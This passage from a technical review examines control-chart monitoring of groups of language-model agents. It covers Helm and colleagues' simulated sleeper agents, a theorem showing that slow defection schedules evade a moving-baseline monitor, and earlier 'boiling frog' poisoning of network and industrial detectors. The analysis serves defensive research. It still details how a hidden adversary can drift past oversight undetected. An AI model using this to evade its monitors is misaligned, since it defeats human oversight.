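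A jump affects only one of the 199 differences in a baseline of 200. After a jump of 10σ, d(t) is about 12% too large, while s(t) is five times too large when the baseline is half old and half new. A steady drift adds b²/2 to the estimated variance, which is negligible at the speeds in the table, so the lag formula with a known σ is nearly correct again. A drift of 0.03σ per step then raises an alarm at about every second step.

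This also causes more false alarms. After an honest jump of 10σ, the average measurement stays outside the limits for 133 steps instead of 18. The estimate restores the chart's sensitivity to change from any source, which leaves less room for both honest and hostile drift.

The estimate d(t) also relies more heavily on independence than s(t) does. Because the agents have memories, neighbouring measurements tend to be similar and their differences small. If the correlation between neighbours is 0.5, d(t) is only 71% of the true standard deviation. Limits set at a nominal three standard deviations are then actually at 2.1, and the false alarm rate rises from 0.27% to 3.4%. The operator could correct for this by choosing k from a long run of a healthy system, or by measuring less often. Helm and colleagues do not test this estimate, which seems an obvious one to try next.

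### What accumulation changes

Helm and colleagues suggest combining the moving-baseline chart with a statistic sensitive to cumulative displacement, such as a CUSUM. A CUSUM's sensitivity to this displacement depends on its reference, the mean it subtracts from each measurement before adding up the deviations.

If a CUSUM uses the moving mean m(t) as its reference, the deviations after a jump are large at first, shrink as new measurements fill the baseline, and average zero after w steps. The allowance then brings the running total back down, and the chart returns to its usual alarm rate. The CUSUM therefore absorbs a lasting shift just as the Shewhart version does, although it is more likely to detect a small shift before absorbing it.

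Under a steady drift, the deviations average b(w + 1)/2, so this CUSUM behaves roughly as if the process had shifted by that amount and stayed there. JMP, a maker of statistical software, gives the average number of steps before an alarm for a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5σ and a threshold of 5σ: about 465 on a healthy process, 139 after a shift of 0.25σ, 38 after a shift of 0.5σ and 10 after a shift of 1σ. With w = 200, these shifts correspond to drifts of 0.0025σ, 0.005σ and 0.01σ per step.

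With accumulation, a drift of 0.01σ per step raises an alarm about every ten steps, compared with about every 140 on the Shewhart version with a re-estimated spread. The growth of s(t) does less harm because the ceiling of 1.74 standard deviations on the lag is well above the allowance of 0.5. Slower drifts still pass. At 0.0005σ per step the lag is only 0.05σ, which hardly changes the alarm rate, yet the process moves five standard deviations in 10,000 steps. Accumulation therefore lowers the speed of drift that the monitor tolerates, whether the drift is honest or hostile.

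A fixed reference does not absorb drift. If the operator always subtracts the calibration mean, deviations keep growing under any steady drift, however slow. At 0.001σ per step, the mean shift exceeds the allowance after 500 steps, and the total reaches the threshold about 100 steps later, even without random scatter.

Legitimate drift adds to the total in the same way. In JMP's table, a lasting shift of half a standard deviation triggers a fixed-reference CUSUM after 38 steps on average and a Shewhart chart after 155, so the CUSUM gives false alarms sooner when the shift comes from honest learning. The operator can reset the total to zero after each alarm, but it starts to climb again at once because the group has not returned to its old state.

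Replacing a fixed reference with a moving one changes the allowance from a limit on how far the group may move from its calibration state to a limit on how fast it may move. An operator who knows that honest learning stays within a certain distance of that state could keep the reference fixed, set the allowance to that distance and accept any speed, but there may be no such distance for agents that follow the news.

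### Continuously updated limits in process control

Engineers who update control limits face absorption even when the healthy process never changes. Huberts, Schoonhoven and Does (2019), in *The effect of continuously updating control chart limits on control chart performance*, simulated 100,000 charts for each of 16 scenarios. Each chart started with a baseline of 5 or 200 clean samples of five measurements each, and the baseline then grew until the chart had processed about 2,000 samples. Unlike a moving window, this baseline never dropped a sample because of its age.

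In some scenarios, faults shifted the mean, and each fault lasted until the chart raised an alarm. The researchers modelled two kinds of operator. One cannot find the cause of an alarm and relies on the chart, so only samples that raise no alarm enter the baseline. The other can find the cause. This operator keeps the samples behind false alarms, traces each real fault to its start and removes all the faulty samples.

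The table gives the average number of samples between false alarms once the updating is over and the process is healthy, for charts that started with 200 samples. The small faults shifted the mean by 0.5σ and had a 1% chance of beginning at each sample. The large faults shifted it by 3σ and had a 10% chance of beginning at each sample.

| Data behind the final baseline | Shewhart | CUSUM | EWMA |
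|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 clean samples, no updating | 371 | 347 | 346 |
| Small faults, cause found | 371 | 344 | 344 |
| Small faults, cause not found | 208 | 226 | 205 |
| Large faults, cause found | 371 | 344 | 343 |
| Large faults, cause not found | 371 | 219 | 44 |

Small faults harmed the Shewhart chart most. When the operator could not find the cause, the chart raised an alarm on only 1.7% of the faulty samples, so each fault lasted about 60 samples on average. A new fault started about 100 samples after the last one ended, so more than a third of the samples that entered the baseline must have been faulty. They pulled the baseline's mean away from the healthy level, and the chart then raised almost twice as many false alarms on a healthy process. For charts that started with only five samples, the average number of samples between false alarms fell further, to 143.

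Large faults had the opposite effect. The Shewhart chart detected 99.99% of the faulty samples at once and kept them out of the baseline. The EWMA chart reacts more slowly to a large jump, because its running average still gives most of its weight to older samples, and it flagged only about 75% of the faulty ones. The rest entered the baseline, each 3σ from the healthy mean. Because the EWMA chart is so sensitive to small displacements, it then raised a false alarm every 44 samples, or every 23 when it started from five samples. A chart that detects small shifts well can thus be bad at selecting samples for its baseline.

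Without updating, Shewhart charts based on five samples were almost useless, because the middle 80% of them had average run lengths anywhere from 33 to 1,897. Updating on clean data narrowed that range to between 335 and 408, which is as good as if the operator had collected 2,000 samples before starting.

This benefit carries over only partly to learning agents. The healthy process of Huberts and colleagues has one true mean, and updating helps because more data gives a better estimate of it. A group that learns has no constant mean. A baseline that keeps every accepted sample would lag further and further behind honest drift, since the average age of its data keeps growing. The rule of excluding samples that raise alarms keeps the baseline from absorbing a large hostile jump, but it would also exclude every measurement after a large honest jump, and the chart would keep raising alarms.

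Huberts and colleagues recommend updating for all three charts only if the operator can find the reason for each alarm and trace a fault to its start. For operators who cannot, *Improved control chart performance using cautious parameter learning* (Huberts, Goedhart and Does, 2022) addresses the problem of undetected faulty samples entering the estimates. Tracing a fault is especially hard with a group of agents, because the group's coordinate does not show which agent changed, and a false answer may have passed from memory to memory for hundreds of steps before the first alarm. The operator would therefore not know which measurements to remove.

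## Slow adversarial drift against a moving baseline

A moving baseline absorbs any change that arrives slowly enough, so its security value depends on how much damage a hostile agent can do while changing that slowly. Helm and colleagues study this with simulated sleeper agents and a theorem.

### One sleeper agent at three speeds

In the main experiments, a single sleeper agent becomes active at step 400. Its defection probability, the probability that it answers with its adversarial phrase, then climbs to 0.75 over 10, 100 or 800 steps. The chart's baseline covers 200 steps, so at least half of it still predates the attack when the two shorter ramps end. During the 800-step ramp, the baseline soon contains only measurements taken under attack. If the defection probability rises at a constant rate during that ramp, it increases by about 0.19 over the length of one baseline.

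Helm and colleagues first ran the attack with a language model in every agent. The group's coordinate moved outside the limits when the sleeper defected almost immediately, but stayed inside them when it defected gradually. In the gradual run, the honest agents' accuracy fell as they stored the false answer and passed it on, and the sleeper gained a large and lasting influence without raising an alarm. Nothing in the simulation acts on an alarm, so the one in the fast run would only have given an operator an early chance to step in.

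A single run gives little information about the probability of an alarm, so they ran 100 replications each with no adversary, with the 100-step ramp and with the 800-step ramp. They counted how often the coordinate left the limits at k = 2, 3 and 5. These replications used the lookup rule instead of the language model. The 100-step ramp caused sharp spikes in the alarm frequency at all three values of k. The 800-step ramp was nearly indistinguishable from no adversary at k = 5.

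That result for the slow ramp is less informative than it sounds. With independent, normally distributed measurements, a healthy chart at k = 5 raises less than one alarm per million steps, and 100 runs of 1,000 steps make only 100,000 checks. Both charts should therefore raise almost no alarms, so their similarity mainly confirms that the limits are very wide. A comparison at k = 2 or 3 is more demanding, but comparing single steps is noisy. At k = 3, 100 healthy runs together produce about one alarm every four steps on average, so an observer would have to add up many steps to notice that the rate had doubled.

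The lookup rule adds another uncertainty, because the false alarm rate depends on rare large deviations in the coordinate, and these can differ between two systems with the same average accuracy. Helm and colleagues support the use of stand-ins that need little computation by citing *Gaussian mixture models as a proxy for interacting language models* (Wang, Sharifi Kiasari and colleagues, 2025). In that model, each agent is a weighted mixture of normal distributions, one per topic, and the weights represent the agent's beliefs. The agents exchange random samples, store them in a small memory and adjust their weights. This reproduced a pattern from an earlier simulation in which language models with memories discussed which flower is the prettiest. The agents formed groups with a common favourite, and some groups were stable while others kept changing. Wang and colleagues claim only that their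 model mimics certain aspects of interacting language models. Their evidence concerns how opinions cluster, so it is of little use to an operator who needs to estimate how often a control chart would raise an alarm under attack.

### What the theorem claims

Theorem 1 of Helm and colleagues asks whether a slow enough attack always succeeds. The adversary has an agenda, which lists a target answer for every question, and a schedule, which gives the defection probability at every step. The attack starts at step t* and ends at step T. Let Δ(T) be the distance between the group's coordinate at step T and where it would have been without the attack, let δ be the displacement that the adversary wants, and let η be an acceptable risk of failure. According to the theorem, some schedule of finite length satisfies both

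P(Δ(T) ≥ δ) ≥ 1 − η

P(alarm at step t) ≤ α + ε, for every step t from t* to T

where α is the false alarm rate of the healthy system, and ε shrinks towards zero as the schedule gets longer.

The claim needs two restrictions. The target must lie below a ceiling, because the coordinate cannot move further than it would if every agent gave the adversary's answer to every question. There must also be enough sleepers to make the outcome reliable, for a reason given in the proof.

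The proof divides the attack into L stretches of w steps each, where w is the length of the baseline. In every stretch, the defection probability is

p = δ / (L·C₁)

The constant C₁ is the distance the coordinate moves in one stretch per unit of defection probability. Each stretch therefore moves the coordinate by C₁p, or δ/L, and L stretches move it by δ. The baseline absorbs a lasting shift within w steps (Lemma 1), so the chart always compares the current measurement with a baseline that lags by at most about δ/L. If L is large, this lag is tiny and the alarm probability stays almost at its normal level.

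The expected number of defections is the probability p multiplied by the duration Lw, which equals δw/C₁ and does not depend on L. Doubling the duration halves the frequency of defections. In the proof, the adversary gives the same expected number of false answers in a slow attack as in a fast one, and causes the same total displacement.

The table applies this to a total displacement of 5σ with w = 200 and k = 3. It overstates the number of extra alarms because it treats the standard deviation as known and the baseline as having absorbed none of the latest stretch's displacement.

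| Stretches | Steps | Displacement per stretch | Alarm probability per step | Alarms expected without attack | Extra alarms, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.5σ | 0.64% | 5 | 7 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.1σ | 0.28% | 27 | 1.3 |
| 500 | 100,000 | 0.01σ | 0.27% | 270 | 0.1 |

In the middle row, the group moves by five standard deviations and the operator can expect about one more alarm than usual. The number of alarms normally varies by about five from one period of this length to the next.

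Helm and colleagues describe this as trading speed for stealth. By their estimate, the duration of an undetected attack grows in proportion to δwφ(k)/(σε), where φ(k) is the height of the standard normal curve at k, so halving the permitted excess ε would double the duration. They treat the excess as proportional to the lag, which underestimates the adversary's chances on a chart with two limits. If the coordinate lags by a small amount x, measured in standard deviations, the chance of crossing one limit rises and the chance of crossing the other falls by almost as much. The net excess is about kφ(k)x². Halving ε therefore lengthens the attack by only about 41%, and slowing a drift reduces the chart's sensitivity to it more than proportionally.

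### Why one sleeper may not be enough

A schedule with an expected displacement of exactly δ would fall short about half the time, so the adversary has to aim for a larger displacement or accept the risk. Slowing the attack does not reduce that risk. If the expected number of defections is ten, the actual number typically differs from ten by about three, whether the attack takes a thousand steps or a million. The total becomes more predictable only if it combines many independent contributions, for example from several sleepers.

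The theorem assumes that the displacement caused by defection is sub-Gaussian with a parameter σ_a, which means that large deviations are no more likely than for a normal distribution with standard deviation σ_a. By a standard bound, the average of n independent contributions of this kind misses its expected value by δ or more with a probability of at most

2·exp(−nδ² / 2σ_a²)

To keep this below η, n must be at least 2σ_a²·ln(2/η)/δ². For σ_a = 1, δ = 1 and η = 0.05, the minimum is 7.4, so the adversary needs 8 sleepers. A schedule aimed at an average displacement of 2 would then reach at least 1 with at least 95% probability.

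The main experiments use one sleeper. For n = 1 and the same values, the bound is 1.2, which does not restrict a probability. The proof also uses a constant and very small defection probability, while in the experiments it climbs to 0.75. The simulations are therefore evidence that a moving baseline can absorb a hostile drift, but they do not test the theorem's schedule.

### From the group's coordinate to honest agents

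A displaced coordinate matters mainly if it reflects a change in the honest agents. Under the conditions of the theorem, Corollary 1 gives a lower bound on how far the honest agents' average position on the map moves, and this bound increases with δ. The argument is that the sleepers are a minority and can account for only part of the displacement, so the honest agents must account for the rest.

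This works only if the displacement is larger than the sleepers could produce alone, because a small movement of the coordinate could come entirely from one sleeper's answers. The argument also depends on how the monitor measures distance between times. If two honest agents swap answers, a distance computed agent by agent registers a change even though their average position stays the same. Helm and colleagues acknowledge that the relation between the two displacements depends on the chosen distance, and leave the exact form of that relation open.

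The simulations give more direct evidence than the corollary because the person running them can read the agents' memories and count the false answers. An operator who could do the same would not need to infer contamination from the coordinate.

### The missing legitimate drift

The theorem assumes that measurements of the healthy system are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. This excludes the legitimate drift that is the reason for using a moving baseline. In a system that meets the assumption, the operator could keep a fixed chart, which would detect the displacement once it was large enough.

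Helm and colleagues expect the results to extend to mixing processes, in which measurements far apart in time are nearly independent. That extension would account for the agents' memories, but would not by itself account for honest learning. Honest learning changes the distribution over time, and the usual results for mixing processes assume that the distribution stays the same.

Honest drift could raise or lower the alarm probability, because it widens the limits but also adds to any hostile drift in the same direction. The theorem covers neither effect, since its comparison is with a system at rest. An attack that does not change the alarm probability of such a system could still change that of a learning system.

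The theorem also assumes the attack is a pure shift, which moves every measurement by the same amount and leaves the scatter unchanged. Helm and colleagues suggest that a strategic adversary could match every property of the distribution except its mean. The sleeper in their experiments has much less control. It gives one fixed phrase with a certain probability, and this random switching between two kinds of answer adds scatter, most of all when the probability is near one half. If the extra scatter lasted, it would enter the baseline too, so it weakens the proof more than it helps the chart detect the attack.

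### Evidence over the whole period

The theorem limits the alarm probability at each step, but an operator can keep records and examine thousands of steps together. Over a long attack, a small excess per step could still add up to many extra alarms. The table above suggests that counting this chart's alarms would not help, however, because the expected number of extra alarms shrinks as the attack slows down. A monitor that adds up the measurements themselves can do much better.

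Suppose the operator adds up every difference between a measurement and its moving baseline, S(t) − m(t), with no allowance and no reset. Each measurement enters the sum once with a weight of 1, then w times with a weight of −1/w as part of the next w baselines. These contributions cancel except for the latest w measurements and the w measurements from before the start. The sum therefore equals (w + 1)/2 times the difference between a weighted average of the latest measurements and a weighted average of the oldest ones. With w = 200 and independent measurements, a displacement of 1σ moves the sum by about 100σ, however slowly it built up, while the sum's ordinary scatter is about 12σ.

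The chart's record thus contains clear evidence of the drift, even though no single alarm decision uses it. But the unlimited sum amounts to a comparison with a fixed baseline, and a non-adversarial change of 1σ also moves it by 100σ.

A cumulative monitor with a fixed baseline has limits of its own. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, analyse a CUSUM against an adversary who knows its false alarm rate and chooses the size of a lasting shift accordingly. They assume a continuously measured process and a chart designed for exactly this shift. Let μ be the shift in standard deviations per unit of time and H the chart's threshold. The average time to a false alarm and the average delay in detecting the shift are then

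(2/μ²)(e^H − H − 1)

(2/μ²)(e^(−H) + H − 1)

If the operator sets H so that false alarms are 10,000 steps apart on average, these formulas give the following delays.

| Lasting shift | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 15 |
| 0.1σ | 605 |
| 0.01σ | 5,640 |
| 0.001σ | 9,370 |

For the smallest shift, the delay is almost as long as the wait for a false alarm, so the chart is little better than chance. Ramtin and colleagues call an adversary covert if the delay grows in proportion to the time between false alarms. This happens when the shift is no larger than about one standard deviation divided by the square root of that time, or 0.01σ in the example. Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) extend the analysis to separate measurements, which are closer to those of a control chart, in *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*. They show that Gary Lorden's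 classical formula, in which the delay grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, no longer holds if the adversary chooses a smaller shift whenever the operator demands fewer false alarms.

A covert adversary can therefore cause only a very small displacement when the monitor accumulates evidence against a fixed baseline. When the baseline moves, the adversary can cause a displacement of many standard deviations, provided it builds up slowly (Theorem 1).

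### If honest agents relearn the truth

The proof adds up the displacement from every stretch, so a false answer given on the first day counts as much at the end as one given on the last day. This assumes that honest agents who stored the false answer do not return to the true one when they later hear it.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose each stretch adds a displacement of C₁p as before, but honest agents also undo a share h of the accumulated displacement. If D is the displacement at the end of one stretch, the next one ends with

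(1 − h)D + C₁p

The displacement stops growing when the amount undone, hD, equals the amount added. It therefore settles near C₁p/h, however long the attack lasts.

In the proof, p shrinks as the attack gets longer, so the displacement settles at a lower level. If h = 0.1, a schedule intended to reach δ in 10 stretches reaches about 65% of it. The same number of defections reaches 20% when spread over 50 stretches, and only 2% over 500. The proof makes the attack harder to detect by slowing it down, but with any steady relearning, a sufficiently slow attack fails.

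This objection applies to a constant, very small defection probability. It is weaker against the ramps in the simulation, which end at a high probability. If the sleeper keeps giving false answers with probability 0.75, the displacement can stay high despite relearning, and the moving baseline still absorbs the gradual rise. But the sleeper must then keep defecting to maintain the displacement, and the operator could find those false answers through spot checks.

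The relearning rate h of real agents is uncertain and probably not constant. In Helm and colleagues' simulation, agents relearn true answers from better informed neighbours. As the false answer spreads, fewer neighbours can supply the true one, so h should fall during a successful attack.

Evidence from language-model agents suggests that relearning can be very slow. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built networks of agents that exchange messages, keep private memories and search a shared simulated web. Some agents promoted invented claims through messages and articles. Honest agents judged each claim for themselves, and those that accepted it published supporting articles. Across 10 models and 540 claims, acceptance among honest agents was as high as 96%.

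The fabricators then fell silent, but their articles and the other agents' memories remained. Acceptance barely declined. It also stayed high in runs where honest agents never published anything, so the honest agents' articles were not the only reason it persisted. The h in the calculation above was therefore close to zero, which supports the proof's assumption that displacement accumulates.

The comparison is imperfect because true and false answers to the same question compete in the simulation of Helm and colleagues, whereas those claims had no true rival spreading through the network at the same time. Yu and colleagues also found that interventions by the operator lowered acceptance from 84.4% to as little as 27.8%, and that targeted refutations and corrections by the platform worked better than general warnings issued in advance. Correction of this kind would raise h, and so lower the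 displacement that a given rate of defection can sustain, even if the chart never raises an alarm.

### Groups of up to 100,000 agents

The main experiments leave open whether a few sleepers can influence a much larger group, so Helm and colleagues simulated groups of 100 to 100,000 agents, again with the lookup rule. They measured contamination, the share of honest agents whose memory holds the adversary's answer, and the alarm ratio, the number of alarms divided by the number in runs without an adversary. A ratio of 1 means that the attack did not change the number of alarms.

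In one setting, 100 sleepers among 100,000 agents contaminated 57% of the honest agents, or about 570 per sleeper, while the chart raised fewer alarms than usual (an alarm ratio of 0.65).

The 57% measures exposure. An agent whose memory holds the false answer may also hold a newer true one, which it would return instead. The share of agents that repeat the false answer could therefore be lower, in which case the measured answers would also change less.

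A fast enough steady drift can lower a moving-baseline chart's alarm rate below its healthy level, which could explain a ratio below 1 under attack. The attack may also have made the group less changeable, because agents that repeat the adversary's fixed phrase no longer follow the changing true answers. The simulation does not separate these explanations from each other or from chance.

In other runs, the attack significantly raised the number of alarms, by a factor of 1.4 to 1.8. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees an almost normal alarm probability only for sufficiently slow schedules. These runs show that contaminating a large group can affect the chart.

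Even so, a ratio of 1.4 would be hard to use in practice. If the operator knew the healthy alarm rate exactly and the checks were independent, it would take about 550 checks at k = 2, or about 9,300 at k = 3, for the extra alarms to exceed two standard deviations of ordinary variation. With one check every ten steps, as in the large simulations, that is 5,500 or 93,000 steps. The operator of a real group would also have to know the healthy rate, which honest learning changes.

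In some settings, the runs without an adversary produced at most one alarm in 4,800 checks, which is too few for a reliable ratio. If there were no alarms, the ratio is undefined and the true rate could be anything up to about 0.06%. When there was one, a single extra alarm under attack doubles the ratio. A ratio near 1 in these settings would not show that an attack left the alarm rate unchanged unless it was based on many more clean runs.

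In the large groups, as in the small one, every agent can ask every other, so a false answer can reach any part of the group in a single exchange. Helm and colleagues note that real networks are sparser and keep changing, and say they have not explored how this affects the spread or detection of a false answer. Yu and colleagues found that the pattern of connections affected how fast false claims spread. A sparser network might slow an attack and give corrections more time to work, but a moving baseline would also absorb the slower drift more easily.

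## Earlier evidence from network and industrial anomaly detectors

Computer security researchers measured this weakness of moving baselines long before anyone ran groups of language-model agents. Their detectors also had to adapt to legitimate changes, since network traffic varies with the time of day and the programs people run. Operators therefore retrained the detectors on recent data, some of which could come from an adversary.

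### Traffic detectors retrained every week

*Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) studies a detector that monitors the links of a backbone network for denial-of-service attacks, which flood a victim with traffic. The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), a method that finds the few directions in which many measurements tend to vary together. It splits each new measurement into a part that follows the four strongest directions and a remainder, and raises an alarm if the remainder is too large. A flood along one route normally leaves a large remainder because the other routes do not change with it.

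Each week the operator retrains the detector on the previous week's 2,016 five-minute traffic measurements, after removing any that raised an alarm, so the baseline moves. An adversary who controls one entry point to the network can make the traffic along a route more variable by sending extra traffic there during the training week. PCA then treats variation along that route as normal, and a flood the following week leaves a smaller remainder. The closest equivalent on a control chart is growth in s(t), which widens the limits.

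On data from Abilene, a backbone network with 12 nodes, the detector missed 4% of simulated floods after training on clean traffic. It missed twice as many when the affected links carried 4% more traffic during the training week, and 24% when they carried 10% more. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (*ANTIDOTE*, 2009) also modelled an adversary who knows all present and future traffic and can add to any link. Against this adversary, the detector missed 38% of floods after a 10% increase in traffic and over 90% after a 30% increase. They call these powers unrealistic and use them only to find the limits of the method.

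They named the gradual version "boiling frog" poisoning, after the folk tale that a frog will not notice water heating slowly. The extra traffic starts small and grows each week. In the 2008 study, growth of 5% a week for three weeks gave the adversary a 50% chance of evading detection. According to *Stealthy poisoning attacks on PCA-based anomaly detectors*, the gradual version needs much less extra traffic than a short attack and takes only moderately longer.

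Removing flagged data before retraining gave little protection. Each week's detector was trained on the previous week's poisoned traffic, so it accepted slightly more poisoned traffic than the detector before it. Huberts and colleagues found the same problem with small faults in factory data.

In 2009 the group tested the gradual version on simulated traffic with the same pattern every week, because the six months of real Abilene data changed too much for the PCA detector to work consistently from week to week. Rubinstein and colleagues argue that failure on unchanging traffic is strong evidence against the detector, because that is the easy case. This is a fair argument that the detector is weak, but the test, like Theorem 1 of Helm and colleagues, leaves out honest drift, so it cannot show how the detector would perform under honest and hostile drift at once.

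### The ANTIDOTE detector

Rubinstein and colleagues built ANTIDOTE to defend against this poisoning. It replaces the mean and standard deviation with a median and the median absolute deviation, which a minority of extreme values cannot move far. The median absolute deviation is the median distance from the centre, multiplied by about 1.49 to match the standard deviation for normally distributed data. ANTIDOTE searches for the directions in which this spread is largest. It also sets its alarm threshold from medians, using a distribution that allows for more extreme values than the normal distribution does.

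For example, a control chart whose baseline has 200 measurements with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 4 has an upper limit of 62 at k = 3. Replacing 20 of those measurements with the value 90 raises the mean to 54, the standard deviation to 12.6, and the upper limit to about 92, so the chart now accepts a measurement of 90. If the limit is computed from the median and the robust spread instead, it rises only to about 64.

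ANTIDOTE performed almost as well as the PCA detector on clean traffic. On poisoned traffic, it missed far fewer floods than the PCA detector at the same rate of false alarms, and it protected nearly every route through the network. Moderate poisoning brought the PCA detector close to random guessing.

This protection depends on the hostile data being a minority of the baseline and standing apart from the rest. A slow drift in a group of agents meets neither condition, because it moves every measurement a little. Under a steady drift, the median lags behind the process by the same amount as the mean, but the robust spread grows faster than the standard deviation. On a chart with a long baseline, the lag therefore never exceeds about 1.35 estimated standard deviations, compared with 1.74 for the ordinary chart. A robust baseline would help against short bursts of strange answers but would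 make the chart slightly worse at detecting a fast, steady drift.

### Bounds on how far a running centre can move

In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010; journal version 2012), Kloft and Laskov proved how far hostile data can move a simpler detector. The detector uses the mean of its past data points as a centre and raises an alarm if a new point is more than a radius R away. It adds each accepted point to its memory and updates the centre. Kloft and Laskov assume an adversary who knows the detector and its data but can only add new points. The adversary moves the centre fastest by placing each new point at the edge of the accepted region, in the same direction every time.

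The result depends on what the detector forgets. Suppose it starts with n points and keeps everything. The first hostile point moves the centre by about R/n, and each later one moves it less, because the memory has grown. After i hostile points, the displacement D, measured in radii, satisfies

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

so a displacement of D requires at least

i = n(e^D − 1)

points. The effort grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and Joseph had derived a bound of this kind in 2006, and Barreno, Nelson and colleagues gave a lower bound on the adversary's effort in *Can machine learning be secure?* the same year.

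A detector that never forgets cannot follow honest change, however. If the memory stays at n points and the detector removes the equivalent of one average point for each new one, every hostile point moves the centre by the same R/n, and

D = i/n

The effort is now only proportional to the distance, which Kloft and Laskov say "cannot be considered secure". Removing a random point gives the same result on average. They also tried removing the old point most similar to the new one, hoping to keep the memory varied. In simulations the centre still moved at a constant rate, which was higher for data with many dimensions.

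In an experiment with real web requests and 20 types of exploit, the adversary supplied all the new data. The detector accepted each exploit after the adversary had overwritten at most 35% of its 250 starting points. These exploits lay close to the edge of the accepted region, so the region's centre did not have to move far.

Kloft and Laskov's work is thus a clear precursor to Theorem 1 of Helm and colleagues. The theorem mainly adds a limit on the alarm probability when measurements vary randomly, whereas Kloft and Laskov assume an adversary who places every point exactly.

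### What a longer memory costs

The moving-baseline chart removes the oldest measurement at each step. Kloft and Laskov treat this rule as essentially equivalent to removing an average point, but it lets the centre move faster because the oldest points are furthest behind. The table compares the rules for a displacement of 3R, assuming the adversary supplies every point and all the starting points lie at the centre. It also shows how far each baseline lags behind honest drift of 0.01σ per step.

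| Memory | Hostile points needed for 3R | Lag after 1,000 steps of honest drift | Lag after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data, starting with 200 points | 3,800 | 5.8σ | 51σ |
| 200 points, average removed | 600 | 2σ | 2σ |
| 200 points, oldest removed | 335 | 1σ | 1σ |
| 1,000 points, oldest removed | 1,670 | 5σ | 5σ |

Keeping all data makes the centre about eleven times harder to move than keeping a 200-point window. But the average honest measurement would then fall outside limits of three standard deviations after about 460 steps of drift, or about 600 if the memory was empty when the drift began.

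Both results follow from the lag formula for the moving-baseline chart, with R replacing kσ and the average age of the data in memory replacing (w + 1)/2. An older memory therefore slows the adversary and the honest agents by the same factor. The choice of which point to remove makes little difference by itself. A 100-point memory that removes the average also lags by 1σ, and 300 hostile points can move it by 3R, close to the 335 needed for the 200-point window.

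### When only part of the data is hostile

So far the adversary has supplied all the new data. Kloft and Laskov obtained a much more encouraging result for an adversary who supplies only a fraction ν of it. Honest points still arrive around the original centre and pull it back, and their pull grows with the displacement. The two forces balance at an expected displacement of

ν/(1 − ν)

radii, which the adversary cannot exceed however long the attack lasts. With 5% of the data, the limit is 0.05R. Reaching 3R would take three quarters of the data. The honest points have the same effect here as agents that relearn the truth, who also keep the displacement below a fixed level.

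The bound agreed well with tests on the web requests. Depending on the type of exploit, the adversary needed to control between 5.5% and 15.2% of the traffic to make the detector accept the exploit. For one exploit with a predicted threshold of 15.2%, a simulated attack failed with 14% of the traffic and succeeded with 16%.

This calculation assumes that the detector accepts every honest point. In practice, once the centre has moved, some honest points fall outside the radius, and the detector rejects them. They then no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a rule that stops the updates and restores a safe earlier state if the false alarm rate exceeds a limit α. The bound becomes

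[ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For ν = 5% and α = 0.5%, this is 0.058R, only slightly more than before.

This bound does not apply to a group of agents, even if very few are hostile, because two of its assumptions fail there. The first is that honest data always come from one fixed distribution. If honest agents learn, they raise the false alarm rate themselves, and the rule would stop updating the baseline just when it needed updating.

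The second assumption is that hostile data does not alter honest data. A poisoned web request does not make other visitors send poisoned requests, but an agent that stores a false answer repeats it. In Helm and colleagues' group of 100,000 agents, 100 sleepers contaminated 57% of the honest agents. If a detector of this kind used each agent's answer as a data point, and only the sleepers' answers counted as hostile, the limit would be 0.001R. If every contaminated agent repeated the false answer, the hostile share would be 57% and the limit 1.3R. The actual limit would probably be between the two, because an agent may also hold a newer, true answer. The limit could still be useful if the operator can estimate how many agents repeat the false answer, but knowing only how many are compromised is of little help.

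### Detectors for industrial plants

The strongest evidence that retraining can be safe came from a water treatment plant. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) tested detectors built from autoencoders, neural networks that learn to compress sensor readings and reconstruct them. The detector raises an alarm if its reconstruction differs too much from the readings it receives. The operator periodically retrains it on readings that raised no alarm. The adversary controls one sensor and reports false values to both the plant's controller and the detector. For example, it might report a low water level in a full tank to make the tank overflow.

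The data came from SWaT, a scaled-down plant in Singapore that recorded 51 sensor and equipment readings every second. Kravchik and Shabtai tried to poison the detector so that it would accept each of ten recorded attacks, but failed every time. On artificial signals, poisoning succeeded only for some types and sizes of attack. They suggested that detectors of this kind are more robust than those for malware or images.

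The later study, *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai, 2021), is less reassuring. It covers seven of the ten attacks, all on water-level sensors. When the detector examined sequences of two time steps, poisoning hid all seven. With sequences of 10 to 30 steps and a strict alarm threshold, the detector still caught one, a slow false fall in a tank's reported level, but missed the other six.

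The two studies differ in ways that could explain the reversal. The SWaT recordings contain only the false readings during an attack, not the true ones. In 2021 Kravchik and colleagues concluded that they could not reconstruct the true values precisely enough, so they simulated the attacks on clean data. They also limited the detector to the three or four readings most relevant to each attack. The detector's resistance to poisoning in 2020 may therefore have come partly from the difficulty of constructing good poison from incomplete recordings. The success of the poisoning in 2021 may have come partly from the detector's narrow scope. Both studies assume an adversary who knows the detector completely.

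A stricter threshold was an effective defence in the later study. The readings were scaled to a range of 1, and the usual threshold was 0.2. At 0.1, poisoning took more data and often failed. The threshold could go as low as 0.05 without false alarms on the SWaT data, because a water plant repeats the same cycles under the same physical laws. A group of agents that follows the news has no comparable cycle, so a threshold that strict would also flag honest learning.

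Kravchik and colleagues found that, on artificial signals, an adversary with unlimited time could make the detector accept almost any attack. They consider such long attacks impractical in a real plant, because ordinary changes there would make the poisoned data ineffective and a human operator would be more likely to notice. Legitimate changes may similarly disrupt a slow attack on a group of agents, for example when the true answer to a question changes and the agents store the new one. This offers less protection on questions whose answers stay the same.

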